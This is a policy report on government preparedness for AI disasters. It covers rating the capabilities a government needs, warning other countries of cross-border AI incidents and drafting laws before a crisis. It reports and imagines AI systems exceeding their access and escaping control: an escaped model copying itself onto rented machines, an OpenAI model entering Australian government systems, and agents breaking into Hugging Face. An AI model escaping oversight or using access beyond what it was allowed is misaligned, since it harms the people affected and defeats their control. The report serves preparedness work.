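In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a version of capability-based planning for AI. They sorted crises into four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. To avoid collecting many versions of the same scenario, they chose three either-or questions for each class and looked for scenarios to fit every combination of answers. For cyber threats, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether a person approves the decisive action.

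The three questions give eight combinations of answers for each of the four classes, or 32 in all. The library contains 28 scenarios, though one chart in the paper has 29. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. The team then listed 65 capabilities, such as containing computing power.

For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates, and gives two scores from 1 to 3. The last column of this table applies the gates and scores to an invented case in which a government cuts off an escaped model's rented computing power.

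| Criterion | What the rater decides | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | No |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes |
| Effectiveness (E) | From 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) | 3 |
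| Externalities (X) | From 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (harms people for years, or harms people who faced little risk) | 2 |

The rater first defines the capability for this scenario, in this case an order to suspend the machines running the model. The rater then divides the crisis into stages and finds the earliest stage when a need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action would reach its target. At hour 0 the model escapes, but no official knows. At hour 6 the developer phones the government, and every copy is still at one cloud company, so the rater judges the capability as if officials used it at hour 6.

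An order at hour 6 would end the escape, so effectiveness is 3. The developer can't stop copies on machines it doesn't control, so the capability is necessary. Some clinics that share the machines would lose their records for a day, so the externalities score is 2. COVID-19 showed why the externalities score matters. British planners had not assessed the side effects of a lockdown, and the lockdown was part of the reason the economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020.

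Deployability needs a separate step because a government that acts later has more time to improvise, but its action may achieve less. Suppose the model spreads to three foreign companies on day 2. The rater asks whether an unprepared government could have cut off the machines by the end of day 1. It probably could not, because it would have neither a drafted order nor technicians who know the company's systems. This capability therefore has to exist before the crisis.

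### The no-regret and insurance rules

Once raters have filled in the matrix, a government can apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. For a capability c and scenarios s, two of the rules are:

No-regret(c) = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

Insurance(c) = |{s : N = 1, E ≥ 2, S ≥ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "count the scenarios", and 1 stands for yes. The no-regret rule counts scenarios in which the capability is needed, helps at least partly and does no severe harm. The insurance rule counts scenarios in which the capability is irreplaceable, helps at least partly and guards against a very severe crisis. S is the scenario's severity, where 1 is a national crisis, 2 a global catastrophe and 3 an existential one.

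The escaped-model scenario adds one to the no-regret count for cutting off computing power, but it adds to the insurance count only if it is at least a global catastrophe. If the worst thing the model does is sabotage one country's ports, the severity is 1 and the scenario adds nothing to the insurance count. Many mid-scale AI disasters would be like this, so a government worried mainly about them should rely more on the no-regret count.

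The name "no-regret" is generous, though, because the rule allows significant side effects. Every scenario in the library is also a crisis, so the count can't show whether a purchase would be worthwhile if no crisis came. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses the phrase more strictly, for investments that benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Better disease surveillance would probably meet both standards, but a team trained only to hunt escaped models might meet only the looser one.

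Neither formula includes deployability or price, so a capability could rank first even if officials could easily improvise it during a disaster. Planners should use the deployability gate as a filter and spend first on high-ranking capabilities that they can't improvise.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they describe the results as illustrative.

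Coordination ranked first under most of the decision rules, and the two leading capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was a rule that counts only decisive actions, those with an effectiveness of 3. Under that rule, containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32 per cent of scenarios, more than any other capability, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent. This seems right, because bringing the responsible people together is useful in almost any crisis but is seldom enough to end it.

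The team suggests that if the ranking holds up, governments could act before they agree on which risks matter most. But the rules that agreed all require an effectiveness of at least 2 and differ only in their other conditions, so some of their agreement comes from that shared requirement. The one rule with a higher effectiveness threshold produced a noticeably different ranking.

Loss-of-control scenarios placed the heaviest demands on government. In some of them, the raters judged as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities both useful and irreplaceable. A single gap could therefore defeat the response, and a government that had built six of the 12 might be little better off than one that had built none. Even with all 12 built, if each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all of them would work at once only about 28 per cent of the time.

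The yes-or-no gate probably exaggerates this, since real responses often partly succeed. The finding still favors completing one working set of capabilities before starting on several others. Biological scenarios depended on far fewer irreplaceable capabilities.

The classes also differed in how much a government could improvise. In 62 per cent of the cases where a loss-of-control scenario called for a capability, an unprepared government could not have used it in time. The figure was 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. Hospitals and cybersecurity teams already exist to handle the last two.

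In the pilot, containment was the only capability that existential scenarios required and global catastrophes did not. It applied to computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Preparing for existential scenarios as well as global catastrophes might therefore require few additional capabilities.

Containment may also be useful in less severe cases. Containing a deployed system was decisive in 32 per cent of scenarios, or about nine of the 28, but only seven scenarios were existential. At least one of the other scenarios where containment was decisive must have been less severe, or a cyber scenario whose severity the team had not yet rated. The comparison also left out national crises, where containment could matter a great deal, as it does in the invented case above.

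### How far to trust the ranking

The research team assigned the ratings itself. In March 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the team's lead author (Mengesha, 2026), argued that AI companies' safety policies neglect coordination. Five months later, coordination ranked first in the pilot. Both conclusions may well be right, but people who had not already taken that position should repeat the ratings.

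One judgement can change whether a scenario counts towards the no-regret score. If a second rater thought that the cloud company in the example also ran intensive-care systems, the externalities rating would rise to 3 and the scenario would no longer count. Each capability has at most two ratings, which is too few to show how often raters would disagree like this. Hammond's objection about staff time applies here too, because a single rater working through the full matrix would face 1,820 pairings and up to five judgements on each. The team tried using language models as raters, but acknowledges that someone must first check them against human experts.

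The team gives every scenario equal weight to avoid predicting which is most likely, but the choice of scenarios then determines the weighting. Suppose a stockpile of medicines helps in all seven biological scenarios of a 28-scenario library and in no others. It scores 25 per cent. If the designers add seven more biological scenarios, it scores 40 per cent, even though the world is no more dangerous. The same thing happened, more crudely, with the 12 terrorist attacks.

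Choosing scenarios by fixed questions makes the bias easier to see but does not remove it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* bases its five core scenarios, each with two endings, on two other variables, how fast AI progresses and whether one actor dominates it. A government that started from those scenarios might well want different capabilities.

The library has two weaknesses for mid-scale disasters. It leans towards severe scenarios, because the team preferred them whenever there was a choice, and it has no class for ordinary products that fail on a large scale, like the emergency-call assistant that misjudged heart attacks. A government could add a fifth class for such failures and include milder versions of the existing scenarios. It should also revise the library regularly, because the American planning scenarios continued to shape a capability list long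 after the threats had changed.

### Deciding what to pay for first

Mengesha and colleagues say their method shows which capabilities to hold but not when to invest in them. It also doesn't include prices, so a finance minister can't use it to decide whether to hire 50 technicians this year or wait for clearer signs of danger. GAO found a similar problem in 2005, when the department had a list of capabilities but no clear way to divide the money.

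A budget therefore needs some judgement about likelihood, but rough figures may be enough. Officials can easily recalculate the matrix's ranking with different weights, such as counting cyber scenarios twice or giving existential ones half weight. A capability that stays near the top under every plausible weighting is safe to buy early, even if advisers still disagree about how likely a model is to escape. If the ranking does change, ministers will know which disagreement affects the choice.

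Hallett recommends connecting the two methods more closely. Planners would identify the capabilities a risk requires, then re-estimate the risk based on the capabilities they have. A country that can test and trace millions of people faces less danger from a virus than one that can't. Similarly, being able to cut off a cloud customer within an hour reduces the danger from an escaped model, and a country's risk register should reflect that.

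Coordination is a sensible place to start even if the pilot's numbers prove wrong, because the first steps require few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts already exist with AI developers, their suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite a Chatham House study that found governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 rather than beforehand.

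Containment should come next because it most often decided the outcome and is hard to improvise. It will cost more because it needs technicians, legal authority and regular practice. The scenario library is easy to share with allies because it uses only published sources. Several countries could therefore rate the same scenarios and compare their gaps.

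## Warning and helping other countries when an AI incident crosses borders

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the model had done damage, Australian officials could have disconnected their own system, but only OpenAI could have stopped the model.

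In a larger incident, several countries might each control part of the response. Suppose a Californian company's model copies itself onto rented machines in Ireland and Singapore, then attacks hospitals in Brazil. Brazilian officials see the harm first, but they have no authority over the developer or the machines. Irish and Singaporean officials could order the machines shut down if someone told them which ones. The developer knows how the model behaves and what traces it leaves. The model could spread for another day if Brazil's duty officer takes that long to find the right office in Dublin.

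A government that receives no warning may also mistake a malfunction for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rival powers could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. In spring 2026, the United States reportedly almost intercepted a Chinese cargo ship because of a related mistake. American military analysts had used a chatbot to process information about the ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons components bound for Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to intercept the ship when a senior analyst caught the error. CNN broke the story, and Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, retells it in the commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026).

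### What a joint response needs

Brazil would need a contact point in each of the other countries, an office that answers at any hour and can reach people with the power to act. The United States has several candidates, since Treasury leads the AI talks with China, CISA handles civilian cyber defence, and the director of national intelligence heads the new task force. A foreign duty officer should not have to know how the US government divides this work in order to call the right office.

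Governments also have to agree on when to notify each other. National severity grades are a poor guide, because an incident that looks trivial in the developer's country may be serious in the victims' country. As with domestic reporting rules, the threshold should cover likely harm as well as harm already done.

The channel has to work when the two governments distrust each other, and the record of existing hotlines is mixed. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The United States and China announced a secure phone link between their presidents in 1998. But calls on it went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The two countries'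 defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and an escaped agent could do most of its damage in that time. China also left that link dormant during disputes in 2022 and 2023.

A prompt call achieves little if the people on it can't judge what is happening. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists a lack of specialist expertise among the main weaknesses of the existing lines. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the May 2024 AI talks in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In an emergency, technicians on both sides would need to examine the same evidence, such as logs or a captured copy of the program, and agree on what they were looking at.

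Few governments have practised warning and helping each other in an AI incident. A survey of 24 countries by Qiao and colleagues lists cross-border exchange of risk information and exercises among the particularly evident gaps. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, has suggested that defence talks between the US and China might include joint crisis simulations. Testing communication lines is a cheaper form of practice. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour so they could find faults before a crisis.

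### The US–China incident channel

Tsinghua CISS noted that by the summer of 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI. During President Trump's visit to China in May, the two countries' leaders agreed to hold one, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported the preparations for the talks, which were the first official ones devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

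Six days later, the US and China announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". They establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and commit both countries to setting up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports the Chinese release as saying the channel "will also be set up". The September agreement therefore promised a channel but set no date for opening it.

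Later statements added little detail. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that in early October Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes noted that public materials did not cover who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent's main news on AI was that they had reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*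 (2026). As of early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was open.

The threshold for giving notice may be the hardest part to settle. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the September proposal called for notice of AI incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu's commentator writes that the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether an incident meets that description, and that China wants reciprocity so that the United States can't define such incidents alone. China had also not publicly named an office to take the calls.

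The US-China dialogue has progressed further than the channel. Bessent told *The Axios Show* that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological attacks, as Brown reported. Any of these could cause a mid-scale disaster that spreads abroad. Bessent also thought an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had made Beijing take the danger more seriously. The leaders met in Shenzhen even though the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. That is mildly encouraging, although attending a planned summit is much easier than answering an unplanned call from a rival.

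The cargo ship error might not have gone through this channel, because it was a military matter and the two armed forces plan to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) described China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details. Officials will need to decide which channel to use when a civilian model causes a military scare.

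### The Paris Call and the network of institutes

A second promise to share alerts came on 9 November 2026, when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

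The Paris Call has an advantage over the US–China channel because it includes companies, which often discover an incident before any government does. In July 2026, for example, a private alert from OpenAI could have led Anthropic to search its own records sooner. But the companies' promise to share alerts has no deadline, so a company can wait until its lawyers approve. A month after the signing, there was no public record of any company sharing an alert under the Call.

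The international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, has existed since November 2024. Its members collaborate on benchmarks, evaluations and joint testing, and some have agreements with leading developers, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. These links could help with technical assessment in an emergency, since the testers already know one another and use similar methods. But the network has no formal crisis role, and China was not among its founding members. In the hospital example, the United States, Singapore and the European Union were founding members but Brazil, the country under attack, was not, so it would have had to make its own contact with the network.

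### Chatham House's ready-made tools and back-channels

Chatham House wants governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements that they can put into use when a crisis hits. States would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language beforehand, and leave the most contentious questions, such as how to share costs, until approval. Each agreement would come in parts, so governments could use only those that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would monitor and enforce it wherever possible, because nobody has time to create a new one during an emergency.

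Its example is a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. The American-led text was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This is good evidence that a finished draft speeds up a treaty, but weaker evidence about emergencies, since Kigali dealt with a gradual reduction over many years. (What prepared drafts can do for reform after a disaster is a separate question.)

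Some of the proposed tools need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, already has arrangements for coordinating during crises. Chatham House suggests extending them to financial shocks caused by AI, which would cover the earlier example of trading agents that drain the payment system within an hour. A UN office for digital technology could write procedures for other cross-border incidents. Governments could also agree in advance on "red lines" that would automatically start threat reporting, such as evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon.

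Chatham House prefers back-channels for urgent decisions because officials can speak privately. Large international meetings are too slow for an emergency, but they can supply the shared vocabulary that back-channel calls depend on. If two governments have already agreed on what "loss of control" means, their officials don't have to argue about it during the call.

The most practical proposal is for cross-border rapid-response teams, modelled on computer emergency teams and the medical teams the World Health Organization sends to outbreaks. They would help diagnose the threat and coordinate the response. Chatham House suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence and basing the teams in the institutes' network. Starting with allies is realistic, but the teams would be least useful in an incident involving China, where misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The institutes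 would also need new mandates and secure funding.

### What the nuclear notification convention requires

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The drafters worked quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on the subject in 1985. This example supports Chatham House's case for ready-made texts better than Kigali does.

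The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and be significant for another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happened must immediately notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. It must then give them whatever information would help them limit the harm, and answer their questions promptly.

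| | Nuclear convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 120 states | Two |
| Threshold | A release that may cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety | A "serious" incident, with no published definition |
| Speed | Immediately | Promptly, with no published deadline |
| Contents of a notice | Time, place and nature of the accident, then likely cause, expected spread and protective measures | Not published |
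| Contact points | Each member names one, and the IAEA's is available at all hours | Not published |
| Independent technical body | IAEA | None announced |
| Exercises | Regular, run by the IAEA | None announced |

States have followed the convention unevenly, although serious cross-border accidents are so rare that there are few cases to judge by. Japan was in contact with the IAEA from the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. But South Korea complained the next month that Japan had not properly warned it before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea.

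A worse case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium and no state reported a release. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear plant is. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could argue that the convention did not require notice. An AI agreement that covers only "serious" incidents would have the same weakness, because each state would judge whether its own incidents met the threshold.

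### Whether states would report their own failures

Governments have strong reasons to hide an AI incident. Warning other countries could reveal to a rival that a leading laboratory has poor security, or that it has a model nobody knew about. If a secret American model with exceptional hacking abilities escaped, warning Beijing would reveal that the model existed and that there were copies to look for. A government that stays silent also has a better chance of avoiding blame for an escaped model than for a nuclear accident. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden regardless of what Moscow admitted, and physicists could work out what had burned, but an escaped model leaves no such signature.

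The usual reply is that notification depends on self-interest. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman describes U.S.-China dialogue as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". A government whose runaway AI agent is attacking a rival's power grid would strongly want the rival to know that the attack is not an act of war. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue from experience with military maritime talks that Washington and Beijing can keep up a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

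A warning can also be useful without revealing much. It could give the network addresses of the attacking machines, a way to recognise the program and a statement that the government did not order the attack. It need not name the model or describe what else the model can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges of this kind, according to EconoTimes. The nuclear convention also allows for secrecy by making it voluntary to report nuclear weapons accidents, though the five main nuclear powers said they would report them.

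This reply works for incidents that are already harming another country or are about to. It is much less convincing for an escape that a government hopes to contain quietly at home. The cargo ship error suggests why, since the mission stopped in time and the public learned of it months later from journalists. Other countries will therefore need their own ways to find out, through victims' reports, companies that operate in several countries, and shared monitoring like the stations that detected the ruthenium.

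Countries using a warning channel also need to guard against false notices. A government could launch a cyberattack and blame it on a runaway model. The country that receives the notice should be able to check at least part of it, for example by confirming that the machines at the listed addresses are running the program described and that the sender is shutting them down.

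## Laws drafted in advance for the period after a disaster

After a disaster, legislators may have a few weeks or months to pass laws that would have failed before it. Political scientists call this a policy window, and some AI policy researchers want bills ready before one opens. Past shocks show that having a draft ready can help a law pass much faster, but also that the draft may address the wrong problem. An American bill on frontier models was almost finished when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Congress had still not passed it by early December.

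### Why shocks sometimes change law

The term "policy window" comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In the late 1970s, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that they often had a favourite solution long before they had a problem to attach it to. He described three streams that run largely apart from one another:

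- Problems are conditions that officials have decided they ought to fix, often after a crisis or an alarming statistic.
- Policies are proposals that specialists have drafted, criticised and revised, sometimes for years.
- Politics covers the public mood, elections and the strength of interest groups.

A window for new legislation opens when a crisis or an election lets advocates bring together a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political support. If an AI-assisted attack caused a blackout, the public might recognise the problem in an afternoon, but advocates would still need a workable bill and enough votes to pass it.

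Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why policy tends to change in bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. On most issues, a small group of officials, companies and experts is in control most of the time and allows only minor changes. Their control can collapse quickly if critics change how the public sees the issue or take it to a different court, committee or level of government. American nuclear power is one of their main examples. The industry's allies had lost control of the issue by the mid-1970s, several years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident sped up a change that had already begun.

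Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn about at roughly the same time. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that the response depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use the attention. Scientists and engineers pressed for prevention after earthquakes, but few comparable groups did so after hurricanes.

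Later tests support the pattern better than they support the cause. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Bryan Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that government spending in several countries mostly changed by tiny amounts, with occasional very large jumps. Budget figures alone can't show whether a shock caused any particular jump. Kingdon's theory is also easier to apply after a law has passed than to use for forecasting, because analysts can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood in hindsight.

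The most direct test of whether disasters lead to better prevention policies is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt et al., 2021), which followed 85 countries over eight years. It found no general link between how many natural disasters a country suffered, or how severe they were, and whether its prevention policies improved. An AI disaster would be less familiar than a flood and might teach officials more, but by default we should still expect a disaster alone to change policy little.

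### Four shocks and the laws that followed

| Shock | Already drafted | Law and speed | How well it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Years of proposals for federal aid to education | National Defense Education Act, 11 months later | Congress renewed it several times, and its student loans continued under another name until 2017 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Surveillance powers that officials had already wanted | Patriot Act, 45 days later | Congress made most of the temporary powers permanent in 2006 |
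| Financial crisis, September 2008 | A Treasury rescue plan and a proposal for a consumer agency | Bank rescue, 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed; Dodd-Frank Act, 22 months after | The rescue powers ended in 2010, and Congress relaxed parts of Dodd-Frank in 2018 |
| COVID-19, from January 2020 | A British bill for an influenza pandemic, but little at international level | UK Coronavirus Act, March 2020; international Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | The British powers were temporary, and the agreement left important commitments non-binding |

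Supporters of federal aid to education had been losing for years to opponents who objected on grounds of race, religion or local control. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both Alabama Democrats, presented student loans and science teaching as national defence, although the launch provided no evidence about American schools. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958. The law probably lasted partly because students and colleges across the country received its money and would have fought to keep it. A law that prevents AI disasters would have fewer defenders, because the people it protected would seldom know it had protected them.

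*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates could influence AI law after a crisis, describes the Patriot Act as built on surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support. Congress set expiry dates for 16 of its provisions, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Officials later used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, an approaching expiry date helped critics end the practice in 2015. An expiry date is therefore most useful if legislators know by then how officials have used the power.

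Treasury staff wrote their bank rescue plan in April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed. In September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill that would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The House rejected a longer version, then four days later passed a revised one with more oversight. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but within weeks it was buying shares in banks. The law's broad wording let officials switch when their first plan looked inadequate. It also gave them wide discretion, so Congress was right to insist on an inspector general and an outside panel.

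The slower law, Dodd-Frank, may have mattered more. It created a consumer protection agency like one that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed in 2007. In 2018 Congress loosened the act's rules for mid-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

According to Chatham House, COVID-19 caused more than 7 million recorded deaths but led to almost no lasting international machinery for similar threats. In Britain, officials had drafted an influenza bill after a 2016 exercise, and ministers reused much of it in the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in under a week. But the government imposed England's lockdowns, its most drastic measure, under an older public health law. The draft saved time on the measures officials had foreseen, but it helped much less with lockdowns, which they had not foreseen.

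For AI, a closer parallel is the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in March 2022, after the SolarWinds hack of December 2020. Nine months before the hack, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, had published more than 80 recommendations. Congress drew heavily on them for the law, according to *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. Having a draft ready shortened the wait for a law, but the law left the details to CISA, which did not publish a proposed rule until April 2024.

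Most of these cases are well known because a law passed, so they exaggerate the value of having a draft ready. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the Senate soon had gun-control proposals to consider, but the main one, on background checks, received 54 votes in April 2013, six fewer than the 60 it needed.

### What makes crisis reforms last

Chatham House's March 2026 report compares the financial crisis and COVID-19 with WannaCry, a 2017 computer attack that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. It identifies four influences on whether a crisis produces lasting reform:

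- Framing determines whether people treat the event as an isolated failure or a shared danger.
- Authority has to be concentrated enough for quick decisions, and people have to accept it as legitimate.
- Existing laws, agencies or forums turn decisions into action, since crises rarely create these from nothing.
- Enough of the powerful parties must gain from the reform to keep it in place after attention moves on.

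The financial crisis met these conditions unusually well. Banks were failing in all the major economies, central banks understood how the trouble spread, and the G20 already existed. COVID-19 did not meet them, because governments disputed its origin, distrusted one another's experts and competed for vaccines. However, three cases chosen for their differences can't establish which conditions matter most, and Chatham House derives the conditions from the same crises it uses them to explain.

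WannaCry is the most useful of the three comparisons for mid-scale AI disasters, because it would have counted as one if AI had caused it. It infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, disrupted British hospitals and cost the world an estimated $8 billion. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but international rules barely changed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. A similar AI attack might well improve one country's arrangements without changing those elsewhere.

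The type of AI disaster affects which reforms are possible. If runaway trading agents froze payments in every large economy, finance ministries would have a shared problem and established forums for discussing it. If the disaster were an engineered pathogen, countries could argue over who released it, as they have over the origin of COVID-19. If a model escaped from an American company and hurt people mainly in other countries, the United States might resist rules that the victims wanted.

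Chatham House adds that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules written after the 2008 crisis, although it hurt them too. Governments could avoid repeating this unfairness by consulting such countries when they draft AI agreements in advance.

### What a prepared AI package contains

A draft bill is only part of what legislators need after a disaster. A complete package would contain:

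- Bill text in separable parts, so that a dispute over one clause doesn't sink the rest.
- Sponsors from more than one party, including members of the committees that would handle the bill.
- Evidence that predates the disaster, such as incident records, test results and cost estimates, with a plan for investigating the new event.
- A lead agency that already has some staff and money.
- An expiry date, at least for emergency powers.
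- A review clause that says who will judge the law, when, and with what information.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* advises advocates to keep their proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and to circulate them among congressional staff beforehand. Members of Congress tend to take cues from people they already trust, so a stranger may never get a meeting, even with an excellent bill. The essay acknowledges that its examples came from inside government. They therefore support keeping drafts in the Treasury or a congressional committee more than they support keeping them at a think tank.

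The review should be due before the expiry date, so that legislators can use its findings to decide whether to renew the power. Suppose Congress passes an emergency shutdown power in March 2028, after an AI-assisted attack kills 60 people, and the power expires in March 2031. An independent review could be due in September 2030 and report how often officials had used the power and against whom. Legislators would then have six months to renew, narrow or drop it. Duties to report incidents could be permanent, because they do less harm than a shutdown power if they turn out to be unnecessary.

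Drafters can't know what kind of disaster will come, so the most useful clauses are those that would help after many kinds. An independent power to investigate, for example, would be relevant after a blackout, an escaped model or a faulty medical product. Thresholds and technical definitions are harder to settle beforehand, so a draft could leave some of them blank and note the arguments for each option.

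### The case for preparing

If advocates have no proposal ready when a disaster happens, legislators may pass a law that sounds good but makes things worse. After a chatbot disaster, for example, the public might demand strict limits on selling AI models, and legislators might impose them while still letting developers train stronger models in private. Such a law would cut developers' revenue and probably slow their investment, but it would also give outsiders less chance to see what new models could do. Thoughtful people disagree about whether that trade-off is worth making, and they're more likely to judge it well before a disaster than just after one.

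Advocates of AI legislation also have fewer chances to pass it than advocates of most other causes. A coalition that loses a vote on road safety can try again in ten years, when roads will be much the same. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* argues that AI could go from fairly limited to extremely dangerous within a few years, so there may be only a handful of opportunities to pass laws before it does.

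In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments build the ability to regulate AI well later, through trained staff, access to information and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They also recommend whistleblower protections, secure links with allied governments, standards for protecting model weights, and government testing of models before release. They oppose strict regulation now because nobody knows enough about the risks to write good rules. They also oppose leaving AI to the market, because competition encourages companies to underinvest in safety and much of the potential harm would fall on others.

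Much of this differs from drafting a bill and holding it until a disaster. Winter and Bullock want governments to adopt these measures soon, because agencies take years to build. That advice fits the cyber reporting law, whose rules took much longer than the bill. It also doesn't require governments to predict which disaster will happen, since trained staff are useful in nearly all of them.

Winter and Bullock are less convincing about costs. They say the burden on companies would be negligible, with taxpayers paying most of the bill, but mandatory tests before release could delay products and expose trade secrets. They also argue that if AI may soon transform society, almost anything that slightly improves the outcome is worth doing. A government can't use that argument to choose between proposals, because it would justify nearly all of them. A government could also misuse its new capacity,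 although expiry dates and judicial review would reduce that danger.

### The case against relying on a disaster

People in AI safety often call a harmful but survivable event a "warning shot" because it makes a larger danger plain. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) criticises advocates who expect such an event to convince people for them. Elmore thinks the public will often fail to see a clear link between the deaths it causes and the danger of AI. For example, people might respond to deaths involving AI in medical care with a confused debate about end-of-life care, then worry less the next time because they had heard it before.

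The same could easily happen with the emergency-call assistant that misjudged heart attacks. Newspapers might blame ambulance funding, the dispatchers or one careless company, and each explanation would be partly right. Even experts revise their explanations of incidents. For example, a law written before Anthropic blamed its models as well as its security might have covered only test environments.

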